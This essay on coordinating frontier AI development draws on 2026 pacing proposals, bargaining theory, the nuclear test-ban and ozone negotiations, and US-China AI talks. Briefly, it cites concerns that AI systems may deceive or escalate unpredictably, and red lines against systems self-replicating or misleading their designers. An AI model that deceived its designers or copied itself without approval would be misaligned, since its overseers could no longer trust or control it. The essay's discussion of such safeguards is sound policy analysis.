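# Skills needed for coordinating AI development among companies and governments

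## What coordinating AI development involves and which skills it draws on

Coordinating AI development means getting companies and governments to agree on limits, pace, testing or warnings for the most capable AI systems, and then to keep the agreement. Companies or states are coordinating when two or more of them each change what they do on the understanding that the others will too. A company that slows down alone may encourage its rivals to do the same, but this doesn't commit anyone to slowing down.

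Coordinating AI development became a public issue in 2026. Frontier companies, or labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general AI models. In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition, "Pacing the Frontier", urging the US government to back an international framework able to slow AI development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm can keep up. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed within hours. Eleven weeks later, the United States had no new law and no real enforcement, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article. Most of the work of turning agreement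 in principle into commitments remained to be done.

### Three kinds of agreement

In an agreement between companies, rivals promise each other that they will hold back something, such as a release or a training run. Competition is the obvious obstacle to such promises. The July petitioners wrote that each company and country is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow", and that the world lacks the technical and governance tools to set a common pace. Zvi Mowshowitz reprinted their text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

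Competition law is another obstacle. On 18 September four people who pay for AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google over an alleged deal to slow down, as Huamani (2026) reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. The plaintiffs say the coordination largely took place on 12 September, when the heads of the other labs publicly endorsed Amodei's essay. They do not object to a company deciding on its own to slow down. Nor do they object to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Amodei had anticipated this problem and wrote that it would help if the government mediated such talks or at least enabled them. Whatever the court decides, anyone who arranges talks between labs needs antitrust advice from the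 start.

An agreement between companies and a state works differently because a government can offer legal permission and threaten compulsion. On 29 September the leading labs signed a voluntary accord at the White House, promising to police themselves. Amodei asked for more in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). According to Ya Libnan, his suggestions to Congress included mandatory risk assessments, independent audits, and a pause of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a new model to develop the next one. Such rules would be regulation rather than an agreement, though companies would still bargain over their content. David Sacks, co-chair of the president's science and technology council, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that large firms can afford and start-ups cannot.

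States have coordinated little on AI so far. In September, the United States and China agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed on 19 November that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

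Amodei's September essay covered a similar range. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* summarises his proposals. Anthropic would give outside evaluators employee-level access on its own initiative. Companies in democratic countries would coordinate on safety standards and limits, with government help where necessary. Democracies would also seek an understanding with authoritarian governments, which he expected to be considerably harder.

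People disagree about how much a pact among American companies can achieve without one between governments. "If the US labs pace themselves, why would China wait?" asked the economist Christian Catalini, quoted in The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. Because the American lead over China is much shorter than that, he thinks an international deal is probably necessary. He reads Amodei as believing that the right choices at home could achieve most of what is needed. The disagreement is about how long safety research needs, which also affects the skills required. A slowdown of months within one country calls for people who know Congress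 and competition law, while one lasting years also calls for people who can negotiate with Beijing.

### The stages of an agreement

Agreements of every kind go through roughly the same stages, and each stage requires different skills. Someone puts the matter on the agenda, the parties talk informally, bargain and draft a text, each party wins support at home, the parties check compliance, and a governing body runs the arrangement afterwards. This order is simplified, since negotiators often consult their own side before they meet the other.

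**Agenda-setting.** Before anyone negotiates, somebody has to persuade governments or company boards that a problem exists and that an agreement could ease it. The political scientist Peter Haas calls a group of experts who do this an *epistemic community*, a term he refined from earlier scholarship. His *Introduction* to a special issue of *International Organization* (Haas 1992) defines it as a network of professionals with recognised expertise in some domain and an authoritative claim to knowledge that bears on policy there. Its members share values, beliefs about what causes the problem, standards for judging evidence, and a policy project. In Haas's account, officials turn to these experts when they face a question they cannot judge for themselves. The experts describe the problem in a way that implies what each state's interests are, and some of them then take posts in ministries and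 international secretariats, where their view becomes routine. One of his examples is the specialists who framed the threat to the ozone layer for governments and then proposed policies to meet it.

An epistemic community can be less united than the definition suggests. Adler (1992) found in *The emergence of cooperation* that the American experts who developed the idea of nuclear arms control were several factions with common rivals. Haas concludes from a study of economic planning after the Second World War that experts' agreement had influence only in areas removed from political struggle. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, criticizes most later research for looking narrowly at groups of scientists, although Haas had written that members need not be natural scientists. Lawyers and diplomats can also belong. This stage requires technical knowledge and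 the ability to explain it so that an official can act on it.

**Informal talks.** Parties who distrust each other often cannot begin with an official meeting, since anything said there commits a government. The United States Institute of Peace distinguishes *Track 1 diplomacy*, in which governments negotiate officially, from *Track 2 diplomacy*, in which unofficial representatives meet with no government participation. In Track 1.5, outside experts meet with officials who attend in a personal capacity. The Super Intelligence Dialogue between Washington and Beijing is Track 1. The talks that led to the 1993 Oslo Accords between Israel and the Palestine Liberation Organization started as Track 2 and ended as Track 1.

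Unofficial participants can try out an idea without anyone having to defend it afterwards, and the same people can meet for years and come to trust each other. Their conclusions have no official weight, though, and change little unless officials hear about them. USIP's specialists stress what they call transfer, which means getting ideas to people with authority through confidential briefings, memos or personal contacts. A convener therefore needs discretion, patience, knowledge of how the other side thinks, and access to officials at home.

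**Bargaining.** What a party will accept depends on what it can get without a deal. Negotiators call this its best alternative to a negotiated agreement (BATNA), a concept that Harvard's Program on Negotiation credits to Roger Fisher, William Ury and Bruce Patton's book *Getting to Yes*. Ivey Business Journal's *How no-deal options can drive great deals* defines it as the most promising course a party would take if it said no. A lab that expects to win an open race has a strong BATNA and will sign only a pact that leaves it better off than winning would. A skilled negotiator estimates both sides' limits, often from hints, and finds terms that both prefer to having no deal. Some of this work happens away from the table, for instance when a government makes refusal less attractive.

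**Drafting.** Negotiators have to put a shared understanding into words that both sides read the same way. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) gives two accounts of the Shenzhen meeting that show how much can remain unsettled. Bessent said the leaders agreed that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". The Chinese news agency Xinhua reported that Xi spoke of preventing security risks and keeping AI under human control, which is broader and doesn't mention military decisions. A treaty lawyer would ask which actions are major, and whether a person who approves a list of targets in ten seconds has taken part in the decision. Vague wording may be necessary to reach any agreement at all, and an experienced drafter knows which gaps the parties can accept.

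**Winning support at home.** Putnam (1988), in *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, described international negotiation as a *two-level game* in which a leader bargains both with foreign counterparts and with parties, agencies and interest groups at home. An agreement has to be accepted at both levels. Putnam called the range of agreements that would gain enough support at home a side's *win-set*. A deal is possible only where the two sides' win-sets overlap.

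Putnam's main case is the Bonn economic summit of 1978. West Germany agreed to extra public stimulus worth 1 per cent of its national product, Japan pledged new efforts towards 7 per cent growth, and President Carter promised to free American oil prices by the end of 1980. In each government, a faction already wanted the policy that foreigners were demanding but had been too weak to win alone. American officials sometimes invited their foreign counterparts to press the United States harder on oil imports. Putnam concludes that the outside pressure was necessary but would have failed without allies inside. The same logic appears in current trade talks. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, the consultant George Chen remarked that a farm deal with China could help Trump in agricultural states after his party's midterm losses.

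Putnam's scheme also applies to companies, since he wrote it for any two organisations whose members must approve a deal. Meta's chief scientist signed the pacing petition on the same day that its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, attacked rival labs for their "doom", The Next Web reported. A lab's representative may make a promise sincerely and then fail to persuade the board to keep it. Putnam calls this involuntary defection, and fear of it can prevent an agreement just as surely as fear of deliberate cheating. So a negotiator's credibility abroad depends partly on a record of winning approval for deals at home. Robert Strauss, who led the American side in the Tokyo Round of trade talks, said that he spent as much time negotiating with industry, labour and Congress as with foreign governments. Winning such support is work for political operators, who have experience getting decisions made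 in government, for instance as legislative aides, campaigners or lobbyists.

Once an agreement is in force, each party wants to verify that the others are keeping it, through inspections, audits or counts of computer chips. This requires engineers who understand what a violation would look like and people who can negotiate access, because companies and armies will resist showing more than they must.

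Running an institution that coordinates AI development involves hiring staff, securing a budget, handling complaints and revising the rules as the technology changes. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog* reported that OpenAI called in June 2026 for an international organisation that could help the world take coordinated action, "including slowing frontier development when needed". Building such a body takes administrators with enough standing that member governments keep providing money and information.

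### Two companies consider a pause

The parties to the Bonn bargain were allies and hardly worried about cheating. The text had no safeguards against it, and Germany and Japan carried out their parts more than six months before Carter acted on oil prices. Frontier AI companies have more reason to worry about cheating. A small invented example shows what verification can and can't do for them.

Companies A and B each choose whether to pause work on their next model. The numbers stand for everything a company cares about, including safety.

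| | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | A gets 20, B gets 20 | A gets −55, B gets 35 |
| **A continues** | A gets 35, B gets −55 | A gets 0, B gets 0 |

If B pauses, A gets 20 by pausing too and 35 by continuing. If B continues, A loses 55 by pausing and gets 0 by continuing. Continuing is better for A either way, and the same is true for B. Both therefore continue and get 0, although each would have gotten 20 if both had paused. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios compared the real labs' situation to one. A promise alone does not help, because a company that believes its rival's promise gains 15 by breaking its own.

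Verification, combined with a penalty for a company that continues while the other pauses, changes these payoffs. The expected penalty is the chance of detection multiplied by the size of the penalty, so a penalty of 40 with a 50% chance of detection gives an expected penalty of 20. This lowers the reward for continuing alone from 35 to 15, which is less than the 20 from pausing. The joint pause is then stable because neither company gains by leaving it. Any expected penalty above 15 would also make it stable.

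The bottom right cell has not changed. If B continues, A still gets 0 by continuing and loses 55 by pausing, so joint continuation is also stable. Two companies that are both continuing can keep doing so, even though each would pause if the other did.

If B pauses with probability *p*, pausing gives A an average of 20*p* − 55(1 − *p*), and continuing gives 15*p*. Pausing is therefore better for A only when *p* exceeds 55/60, or about 92 per cent. If the expected penalty were raised to 70, this threshold would fall to 50 per cent. Fast detection can also lower the threshold. If A could spot B's violation early and resume work, so that pausing alone gave A −5 instead of −55, the threshold would be 50 per cent even with the original penalty.

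Verification changes the payoffs, and better verification reduces the trust that the parties need. They have to build the remaining trust through communication. The companies might announce their pauses at the same time, or have a mediator they both trust carry assurances between them. Each also has to convince the other that its board will not overrule its chief executive, so A's estimate of *p* depends partly on B's internal politics.

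Bargaining is needed again if the companies are unequal. In this example, each company gets 0 without a deal, so the 20 it would get from an equal pause is attractive. Suppose instead that A has a long lead and expects 25 from an open race. An equal pause would then leave A worse off than racing, so B or a government would have to offer A something more.

The example has one round and two players who know every number. Real companies deal with each other repeatedly, which usually makes cheating less tempting because a company that cheats could lose future deals. This deterrent is weaker if a company believes that one decisive lead would settle the race. Coordination also gets harder with more companies, since each must be confident that all the others will cooperate.

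### The AI safety community

The *AI safety community* consists of researchers, organisations and funders who work to prevent severe harm from advanced AI. Many of its members came from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with given resources, or from the rationalist movement, which grew up around online writing about how to reason well. They work in universities, non-profit groups such as the AI Futures Project, frontier companies and government, so the community has no clear boundary, and they disagree about how fast AI should advance. They know the coordination problem well. *What if we just didn't build AGI?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes how everyone may privately think the race is mad while nobody wants to be the one urging caution. For most of its history, the community has recruited mainly researchers, largely because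 it saw the danger primarily as an unsolved technical problem.

Researchers are well placed to set an agenda and design verification. In theory, the stages in between more often belong to other professions. We can check this division of labour against past and present attempts at coordination, from the nuclear test-ban talks to the AI summits, by looking at who did the work, what careers they came from, and which of their skills affected the result. We can then ask whether the AI safety community has trained, hired and funded people with those skills.

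## Scientists and diplomats in the nuclear test-ban talks and the Montreal Protocol

In the summer of 1958 the United States sent three physicists to Geneva to negotiate with the Soviet Union over how to detect secret nuclear tests under a treaty banning them. Public alarm about testing had grown since 1954, when an American hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll spread fallout over about 7,000 square miles and contaminated a Japanese fishing boat. President Eisenhower refused to open political talks on a ban until scientists had agreed on a monitoring system. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, dismissed technical talks as stalling, but accepted them in May.

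The Conference of Experts ran from 1 July to 21 August. It was the first time governments had given a group of scientists an independent negotiating task and called it a technical investigation, according to Jacobson and Stein's *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians* (1966).

### Who went to Geneva

James Fisk, a physicist and vice-president of Bell Telephone Laboratories, chaired the Western panel. The other Americans were Robert Bacher, a physics professor at the California Institute of Technology, and Ernest Lawrence, director of the University of California Radiation Laboratory. Britain, France and Canada also sent scientists.

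American officials had chosen their three scientists for balance. Barth writes in *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations* that Lawrence opposed a test ban, Bacher moderately favoured one and Fisk was neutral. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* records an official advising against appointing any of the "extremists" as chairman. He thought a known supporter of a ban would be politically safer, because Moscow could not then blame a failure on the chairman's bias.

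No diplomat sat on the American panel. The State Department sent three advisers, including its officer in charge of disarmament affairs, a fairly junior official of 33. The Soviet chairman, Yevgeni Fedorov, was a geophysicist who had worked on the sputnik programme. He brought several distinguished scientists and Semen Tsarapkin, a senior diplomat who had served in Washington during the war and at the United Nations since 1947. Tsarapkin never spoke in the formal sessions, but the other participants could see that he did much to decide the Eastern position.

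The American secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, called the experts' job purely scientific and told reporters, "I do not anticipate that there will be any need for political guidance." Eisenhower gave the same experts a larger purpose, telling them that their conference was "designed to contribute to disarmament and peace" (The American Presidency Project, *Telegram to the Delegates to the Geneva Technical Conference*).

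### The control system

The experts designed a network of stations that would detect radio signals and pressure waves in air and water, and collect radioactive debris. Underground tests were the hardest to monitor, because at a distance only seismic waves reveal them. American seismologists told explosions from earthquakes mainly by the first movement of the ground. An explosion pushes outward in every direction, so every station records a push, whereas in an earthquake some stations usually record a pull. Western scientists wanted five stations to record that first movement clearly. The spacing of the stations therefore determined how small an explosion the network could identify.

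| Design | Posts | What it could do underground, on Western estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet proposal | 100 to 110 | Identify 5% of 1-kiloton explosions, 50% of 5-kiloton and 90% of 20-kiloton |
| First Western design | About 650 | Identify 90% of 1-kiloton explosions |
| Agreed system | 160 to 170 on land, about 10 ships | Recognise as natural about 90% of earthquakes as strong as a 5-kiloton explosion, but few as strong as a 1-kiloton one |

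Each agreed post needed about 30 specialists, and 15 to 20 of the posts would be in the Soviet Union. The network would still leave 20 to 100 events a year, each at least as strong as a 5-kiloton explosion, that might be earthquakes or bombs, so inspectors would have to visit those sites.

Cutting the number of posts from 650 to 170 meant accepting that a country might get away with small tests. Whether the United States could accept this depended on what a cheating country would learn from such tests and how much the risk mattered, which is a political judgement. Fisk tried desperately to get an answer from Washington but could not. On 11 August the two sides agreed to recommend the 170-post system anyway. Jacobson and Stein write that some of the Western scientists probably realised only around then that diplomats would treat their figures as the starting point for a treaty.

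The scientists won some concessions in the talks. In *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, Scoville, an adviser to the Western delegation, counted three political concessions by the Soviet side: flights to collect air samples, manned posts inside the country, and the principle of inspection. He thought that the Soviets gave way when the West held to a sound technical position. The scientists also made mistakes through inexperience. An American cited a nuclear test to prove that a violator could hide an explosion's radio signal, then had to admit that the bomb had been 75 feet underground. This greatly amused the Soviet delegation, and the point remained partly unclear in the official record.

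### New data and the 1959 dispute

All the conclusions about underground tests rested on one small explosion, a 1.7-kiloton American shot called Rainier, fired in September 1957. In October 1958, within weeks of the experts' report, five underground explosions in a US test series called Hardtack II produced useful seismic records. These records suggested that small explosions were considerably harder to detect and identify than the experts had thought. Fisk told senior officials that the new data were much more reliable than Rainier's, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva Test Group*.

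By then Soviet diplomats were citing the experts' report, which had found monitoring feasible, to argue that countries did not need to agree on inspection first. The Federation of American Scientists noted this argument in its newsletter that October. When the Americans presented the Hardtack figures in January 1959, the Soviet side refused for months to consider them. Scientists from both countries met in November to discuss the data.

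The American and Soviet scientists couldn't agree even on how to fit a line to the data. If *Y* is an explosion's yield in kilotons and *M* the seismic magnitude it produces, the Americans fitted *M* = 3.65 + log *Y* and the Soviets *M* = 4.2 + ⅔ log *Y*. The two formulas differ by only about 0.1 at 20 kilotons but by 0.55 at 1 kiloton. The difference at low yields mattered a great deal because weak earthquakes are much more common than strong ones. The 1958 experts had estimated that 10,000 earthquakes a year worldwide were stronger than a 1-kiloton explosion. The Americans now estimated 25,000 and the Soviets 3,000. On the American figure, monitors would have to distinguish a small test from about eight times as many earthquakes as on the Soviet figure.

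Scientists also disagreed about how well a country could conceal a nuclear test. Physicists at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, had calculated that exploding a bomb in a huge underground cavity could weaken its seismic signal by a factor of up to 300. Soviet scientists rejected the theory, and one suggested that a cavity might strengthen the signal.

The argument ended without agreement, and Barth found that every scientist's position matched his nationality. Robert Gilpin, a political scientist writing in 1962, blamed Soviet bad faith. Barth, who read the verbatim records, is more cautious. He found no sign that the Soviet scientists disbelieved their own arguments, and the American instructions contained no order to stress disagreement. In his account, the data were uncertain enough to support both readings.

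Hans Bethe, an American physicist who wanted a test ban, showed that evidence still mattered. In 1958 he presented a paper arguing that a country could not cheat by muffling an underground explosion. A year later he defended the theory that a cavity could muffle one, even though this damaged the case for the treaty he favoured. He still ended up on his government's side in the talks, however.

Jacobson and Stein place much of the blame on officials in Washington, who had not decided what size of explosion they could accept missing and had not funded enough research before the talks. Opponents of a ban inside the government also found it convenient to demand an enormous control organisation instead of attacking the treaty openly. Jacobson and Stein conclude that whether states accept controls, and how far, is "preeminently political and diplomatic, not technical". A senior diplomat on Fisk's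 panel could not have changed the Hardtack readings, but he might have asked what would happen to the agreement if the numbers changed, a case for which the 1958 report had no procedure.

### The treaty of 1963

Better research eventually made detection look easier again. By 1962 American scientists had found that the Soviet Union had about 170 shallow earthquakes a year above magnitude 4, rather than the 600 they had estimated earlier. They had also learned that seismographs were five to ten times more sensitive when placed in deep holes. By then the United States had created an Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, whose staff worked on such questions full time.

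That spring a committee of officials, led by the agency, weighed several kinds of treaty. One would ban tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but allow them underground. It would need no posts or inspectors on Soviet territory, because each side could detect nearly all such explosions from outside. Senator Albert Gore had proposed something like it in 1958, and its later supporters included Llewellyn Thompson, the American ambassador in Moscow, and John McNaughton, a government lawyer. But weapons development could continue underground, and the agency feared that the narrower ban would do less to stop nuclear weapons from spreading.

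Negotiators sought a complete ban until 1963 but could not agree on the number of inspections. Khrushchev offered two or three a year, believing that the American negotiator Arthur Dean had indicated that a number in that range would be acceptable. Dean said he had mentioned only eight to ten. In July 1963 Averell Harriman, a businessman and former ambassador to the Soviet Union, led the American side at talks in Moscow, where negotiators agreed on the partial ban in ten days.

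Barth credits the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 with moving the American and Soviet governments to make a serious effort. Jacobson and Stein add that each side had learned most of what it wanted from large tests and had begun to worry more about other countries getting the bomb. Diplomats and lawyers also had an option that avoided the question that had divided the scientists. The resulting agreement didn't end testing, and in the following years the United States tested underground almost ten times as often as the Soviet Union.

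### Pugwash and its influence

Scientists also met unofficially. The Pugwash conferences, named after the Nova Scotia village where the first took place in 1957, brought together researchers from both sides of the Cold War. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who had left the wartime atomic bomb project, ran them for many years, and he and the organisation shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995. The conferences were a form of Track 2 diplomacy, as are some of today's unofficial dialogues between American and Chinese experts on AI.

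The prize is weak evidence that Pugwash influenced any particular treaty. More specific evidence comes from September 1962, when American and Soviet scientists at a Pugwash meeting in London suggested sealed, automatic seismic stations that would need no foreign staff. Within months the Soviet government offered to accept a few of these "black boxes" on its territory. Pugwash thus helped put the idea on the official agenda, and a Soviet scientist could present it at home as partly his own. But the 1963 treaty excluded underground tests, so the boxes were not needed. The conferences probably contributed more by helping participants get to know each other and develop a shared vocabulary. This helped later negotiations, though it is hard to say how much.

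### Tolba, Benedick and the Montreal Protocol

Jacobson and Stein saw three ways to deal with changing technology under a treaty. Governments could let a panel of scientists alter the controls, but they were unlikely to hand over that power. They could review the treaty periodically, which amounts to renegotiating it. Or each side could rely on its own monitoring, as it did under the 1963 test-ban treaty. Two decades later, the negotiators of the Montreal Protocol combined scientific panels with periodic review and got governments to accept the result.

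The Montreal Protocol limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet light. In 1974, chemists warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators and spray cans, could damage the ozone layer, and in 1985 British scientists reported a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. When governments signed the protocol in September 1987, researchers had not yet established that CFCs caused the Antarctic loss.

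Mostafa Tolba, the head of the UN Environment Programme, was an Egyptian microbiologist who had also served in Egypt's government and led its delegation to the UN's first big environmental conference, in 1972. He could follow the scientific argument, and his office allowed him to call meetings that no single government could have called without suspicion. In April 1987 his agency brought together scientists who modelled the atmosphere. They found that their models gave similar results under the same assumptions, which removed one argument for delay. In small closed meetings, Tolba also pushed the heads of the main delegations towards a single text.

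Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, was a career diplomat who did much of his work within his own government. He got federal agencies to approve the American position in late 1986, before opponents in the administration had organised. When they tried to reopen it the next year, the secretary of state and the head of the Environmental Protection Agency defended it, and President Reagan upheld it. Abroad, Benedick used embassies to explain the American case to governments that had hardly considered the issue. The United States wanted to cut CFC use by about 95 per cent, and the European Community wanted a much smaller cut. They agreed to halve it by the end of the century. Much of the detailed record comes from Benedick's book, *Ozone Diplomacy*, so this account may somewhat overstate his role.

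The Montreal Protocol's drafters expected the science to change and wrote a procedure for it. Panels of scientific, technical and economic experts would assess the controls at least every four years. After each assessment, the parties could tighten the limits on chemicals already in the treaty without renegotiating the rest of it. If they could not reach consensus, two-thirds of the parties voting could decide, provided that they accounted for at least half of the parties' consumption of the controlled chemicals. The decision would bind every party, including those that had voted against it. Adding a new chemical required a formal amendment, which each government had to ratify.

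The procedure worked quickly. In 1990 the parties agreed to end CFC production by 2000 and created a fund to help poorer countries comply. In 1992 industrial countries moved the deadline for ending production to 1996. Trade rules had also made staying out less attractive, since members would stop buying CFCs from countries that did not join.

A voting rule like this would not have rescued the 1958 agreement, because the Soviet Union would hardly have let other countries vote to send more inspectors onto its territory. The ozone treaty required nothing comparable, since governments reported their own production and trade. The countries negotiating it also mostly did not see each other's refrigerants as a threat.

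### What AI researchers could take from arms control

In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) of Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, an American government laboratory, argue that AI researchers must work with arms control specialists to develop new methods. They argue that arms control has reduced catastrophic risks before but is unprepared for AI systems that may deceive or escalate unpredictably. Their concern is AI in weapons and military command, not frontier AI development in general.

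They tell researchers to learn how those specialists think about agreements, strategic stability, verification and deterrence. Researchers and specialists should then state their goals, agree on facts and be open about where they disagree. The first steps would be confidence-building measures, in which countries share information without yet accepting limits. The research programme includes tools for checking what military AI systems can do and ways for adversaries to cooperate.

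This is sensible preparation for an adviser. It would have helped the Americans at Geneva, some of whom had to spend part of their preparation time learning each other's scientific fields. It's less complete as preparation for a leader, because Fujimoto and Benz recommend concepts to learn but say little about bargaining or getting an agreement through a divided government, which took up much of Benedick's time. Their claim is narrower than the paper's title, since they want researchers to lead on the research and collaborate with diplomats on the rest.

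Fujimoto and Benz chose the nuclear comparison partly because it offers the longest record of hostile powers making agreements they could verify. They accept, following Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison, that AI differs in important ways. Private companies lead AI development, whereas governments built the bomb. AI also changes quickly, so the technology may be different by the time negotiators finish.

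The ozone case shows that private ownership need not prevent a deal. DuPont, the largest CFC producer, came to accept international limits and said in 1988 that it would stop making CFCs. But CFCs were a small part of its business, and it could hope to sell the substitutes. OpenAI and Anthropic depend on their most capable models, which have no obvious substitute. Negotiators would need people who understand what these companies could gain from a limit, a question Fisk and Harriman did not have to answer in the test-ban talks.

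The speed of AI development is a more serious difficulty. New tests undermined the experts' 1958 report within a few weeks, but the two sides took over a year to discuss the results properly, and then failed to agree. The Montreal parties had a better procedure, but assessments every four years would be far too slow for companies that release several new models a year. An AI agreement would need technical staff who keep testing, and officials with authority to change the limits between summits. Governments would have to decide beforehand how much those officials could change.

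AI is also harder to observe. Under a 1987 missile treaty, inspectors could tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked identical, because their warheads gave off different neutron radiation. Fujimoto and Benz point out that no comparable measurement can show that an AI system is safe. Methods for examining a model's internal workings are not yet mature enough for experts to accept the results as conclusive. The computing power used to build AI is easier to measure, and some proposed treaties would have inspectors visit large data centres. But inspectors could not tell from a count of chips what a finished model can do, or whether an army has adapted it.

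The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 may be a closer comparison for AI than the test ban. Decades of talks have failed to give it a formal verification system. Fujimoto and Benz attribute this to the mix of governments and private firms involved, the global spread of research ability, and the peaceful uses of most of the technology. All three factors apply to AI, which the two expect to be even harder to verify because software is intangible and develops quickly.

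## The United States-China talks on AI

American and Chinese experts began meeting about the risks of AI more than four years before their governments did. In October 2019, the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and a security studies centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing opened a Track 2 dialogue on AI and national security. John Allen, then president of Brookings and a retired Marine general who had commanded NATO forces in Afghanistan, led the American side. Fu Ying, who had started out as an interpreter and risen to ambassador in London and vice foreign minister, led the Chinese side. The group dealt mainly with military uses of AI.

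Computer scientists led the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which first met in October 2023 at Ditchley Park in England, and later in Beijing, Venice and Shanghai. Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal and Stuart Russell of Berkeley convened them with two Tsinghua professors, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang. Yao had taught at American universities for decades, and Zhang had worked for Microsoft and been president of the Chinese internet company Baidu. In Beijing in March 2024, the participants proposed "red lines" for AI systems, including that a system should not copy or improve itself without human approval or mislead its designers about what it can do.

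Frontier companies also held less public talks with Chinese experts. The Financial Times reported in January 2024 that staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian company Cohere had met the experts in Geneva in July and October 2023. The Shaikh Group, a private mediation organisation known for its work on Middle Eastern conflicts, arranged the meetings.

### The official talks of 2024

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2023 to start government talks on AI, and officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the American team. Chhabra was a lawyer who had studied technology policy at a Georgetown University research centre, and Center was a historian by training. Yang Tao, a career diplomat who ran the foreign ministry's North America department, led the Chinese team. Officials from the US Commerce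 Department and from China's science and industry ministries also attended and were the most likely source of technical knowledge.

The Americans complained about Chinese misuse of AI, and the Chinese about American restrictions on their access to technology, especially advanced chips. The two teams published no joint text and held no second round before Biden left office.

Six months after the Geneva talks, at a summit in Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. It was the first time the two countries had jointly said so. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, had laid the groundwork in two years of regular meetings with the Chinese foreign minister, Wang Yi. Sullivan was a lawyer who had earlier helped conduct the secret talks that led to the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran.

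The Lima statement was easier to reach than anything on the Geneva agenda. It was one sentence long, did not affect any company's business and included no means of verification. The United States had already made the same commitment with Britain and France in 2022, so it gave up nothing new. Sullivan and Wang needed to trust each other and judge what each president would accept, but they hardly needed to know how an AI model works.

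### Why trade negotiators led the talks in 2026

Donald Trump met Xi Jinping in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. The two governments set up a Board of Trade and a Board of Investment at the May summit, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). They then discussed AI in their trade talks.

On 20 September the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng met Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, and Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, in New York. They discussed economic questions and held talks on AI, as Xinhua reported in China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Four days later China's commerce ministry called the AI talks the two countries' first AI dialogue under the trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on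 AI* (2026).

Bessent had been a hedge fund manager and Greer a trade lawyer. He Lifeng had a doctorate in economics and had run China's state planning commission. Xinhua's short account of the New York meeting does not name any scientists. The technology executive closest to the presidents was Jensen Huang, then head of the chipmaker Nvidia, who was at both the May and September summits. He had detailed technical knowledge and a commercial interest in selling chips to China.

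The two governments probably chose Bessent and He as negotiators largely for convenience. The two men had led trade talks since May 2025, and the New York round was the eighth. They had staff, a meeting schedule and direct access to their presidents, whereas the channel that diplomats had opened in Geneva had lapsed. China's main grievance about AI, American export controls on chips, was also a trade matter.

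The New York talks covered AI, tariff cuts, the new trade and investment bodies and the extension of an earlier trade truce. When Bessent and Greer called He on 6 November to discuss economic ties, Greer stressed farm purchases, rare earths and other critical minerals, VOA reported, citing Greer's office. George Chen, the consultant who saw a farm deal as useful to Trump at home, also told The Straits Times that farm trade is easier to advance than AI and chip controls. Negotiators who need a result before a summit will naturally spend their time on farm trade. The White House titled its fact sheet on the November trip *President Trump Brings Home Billions in Economic Growth and Strengthens America's Security* (2026).

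Trade officials can also offer concessions on other issues, such as tariffs, in return for cooperation on AI, which the Geneva delegations could hardly do. But Beijing could then make its own demands, probably including access to chips. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened limits on Chinese use of advanced chips, including those that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad. China's foreign and commerce ministries both objected.

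Bessent also had to negotiate inside his own government, which is the domestic half of Putnam's two-level game. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, favoured selling American chips to China, while Bessent took a harder line, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Bessent later played down the difference and said everyone was following the president's instructions. A treasury secretary with no expertise in AI may still be the right person for these internal negotiations, because he can argue with another cabinet member as an equal.

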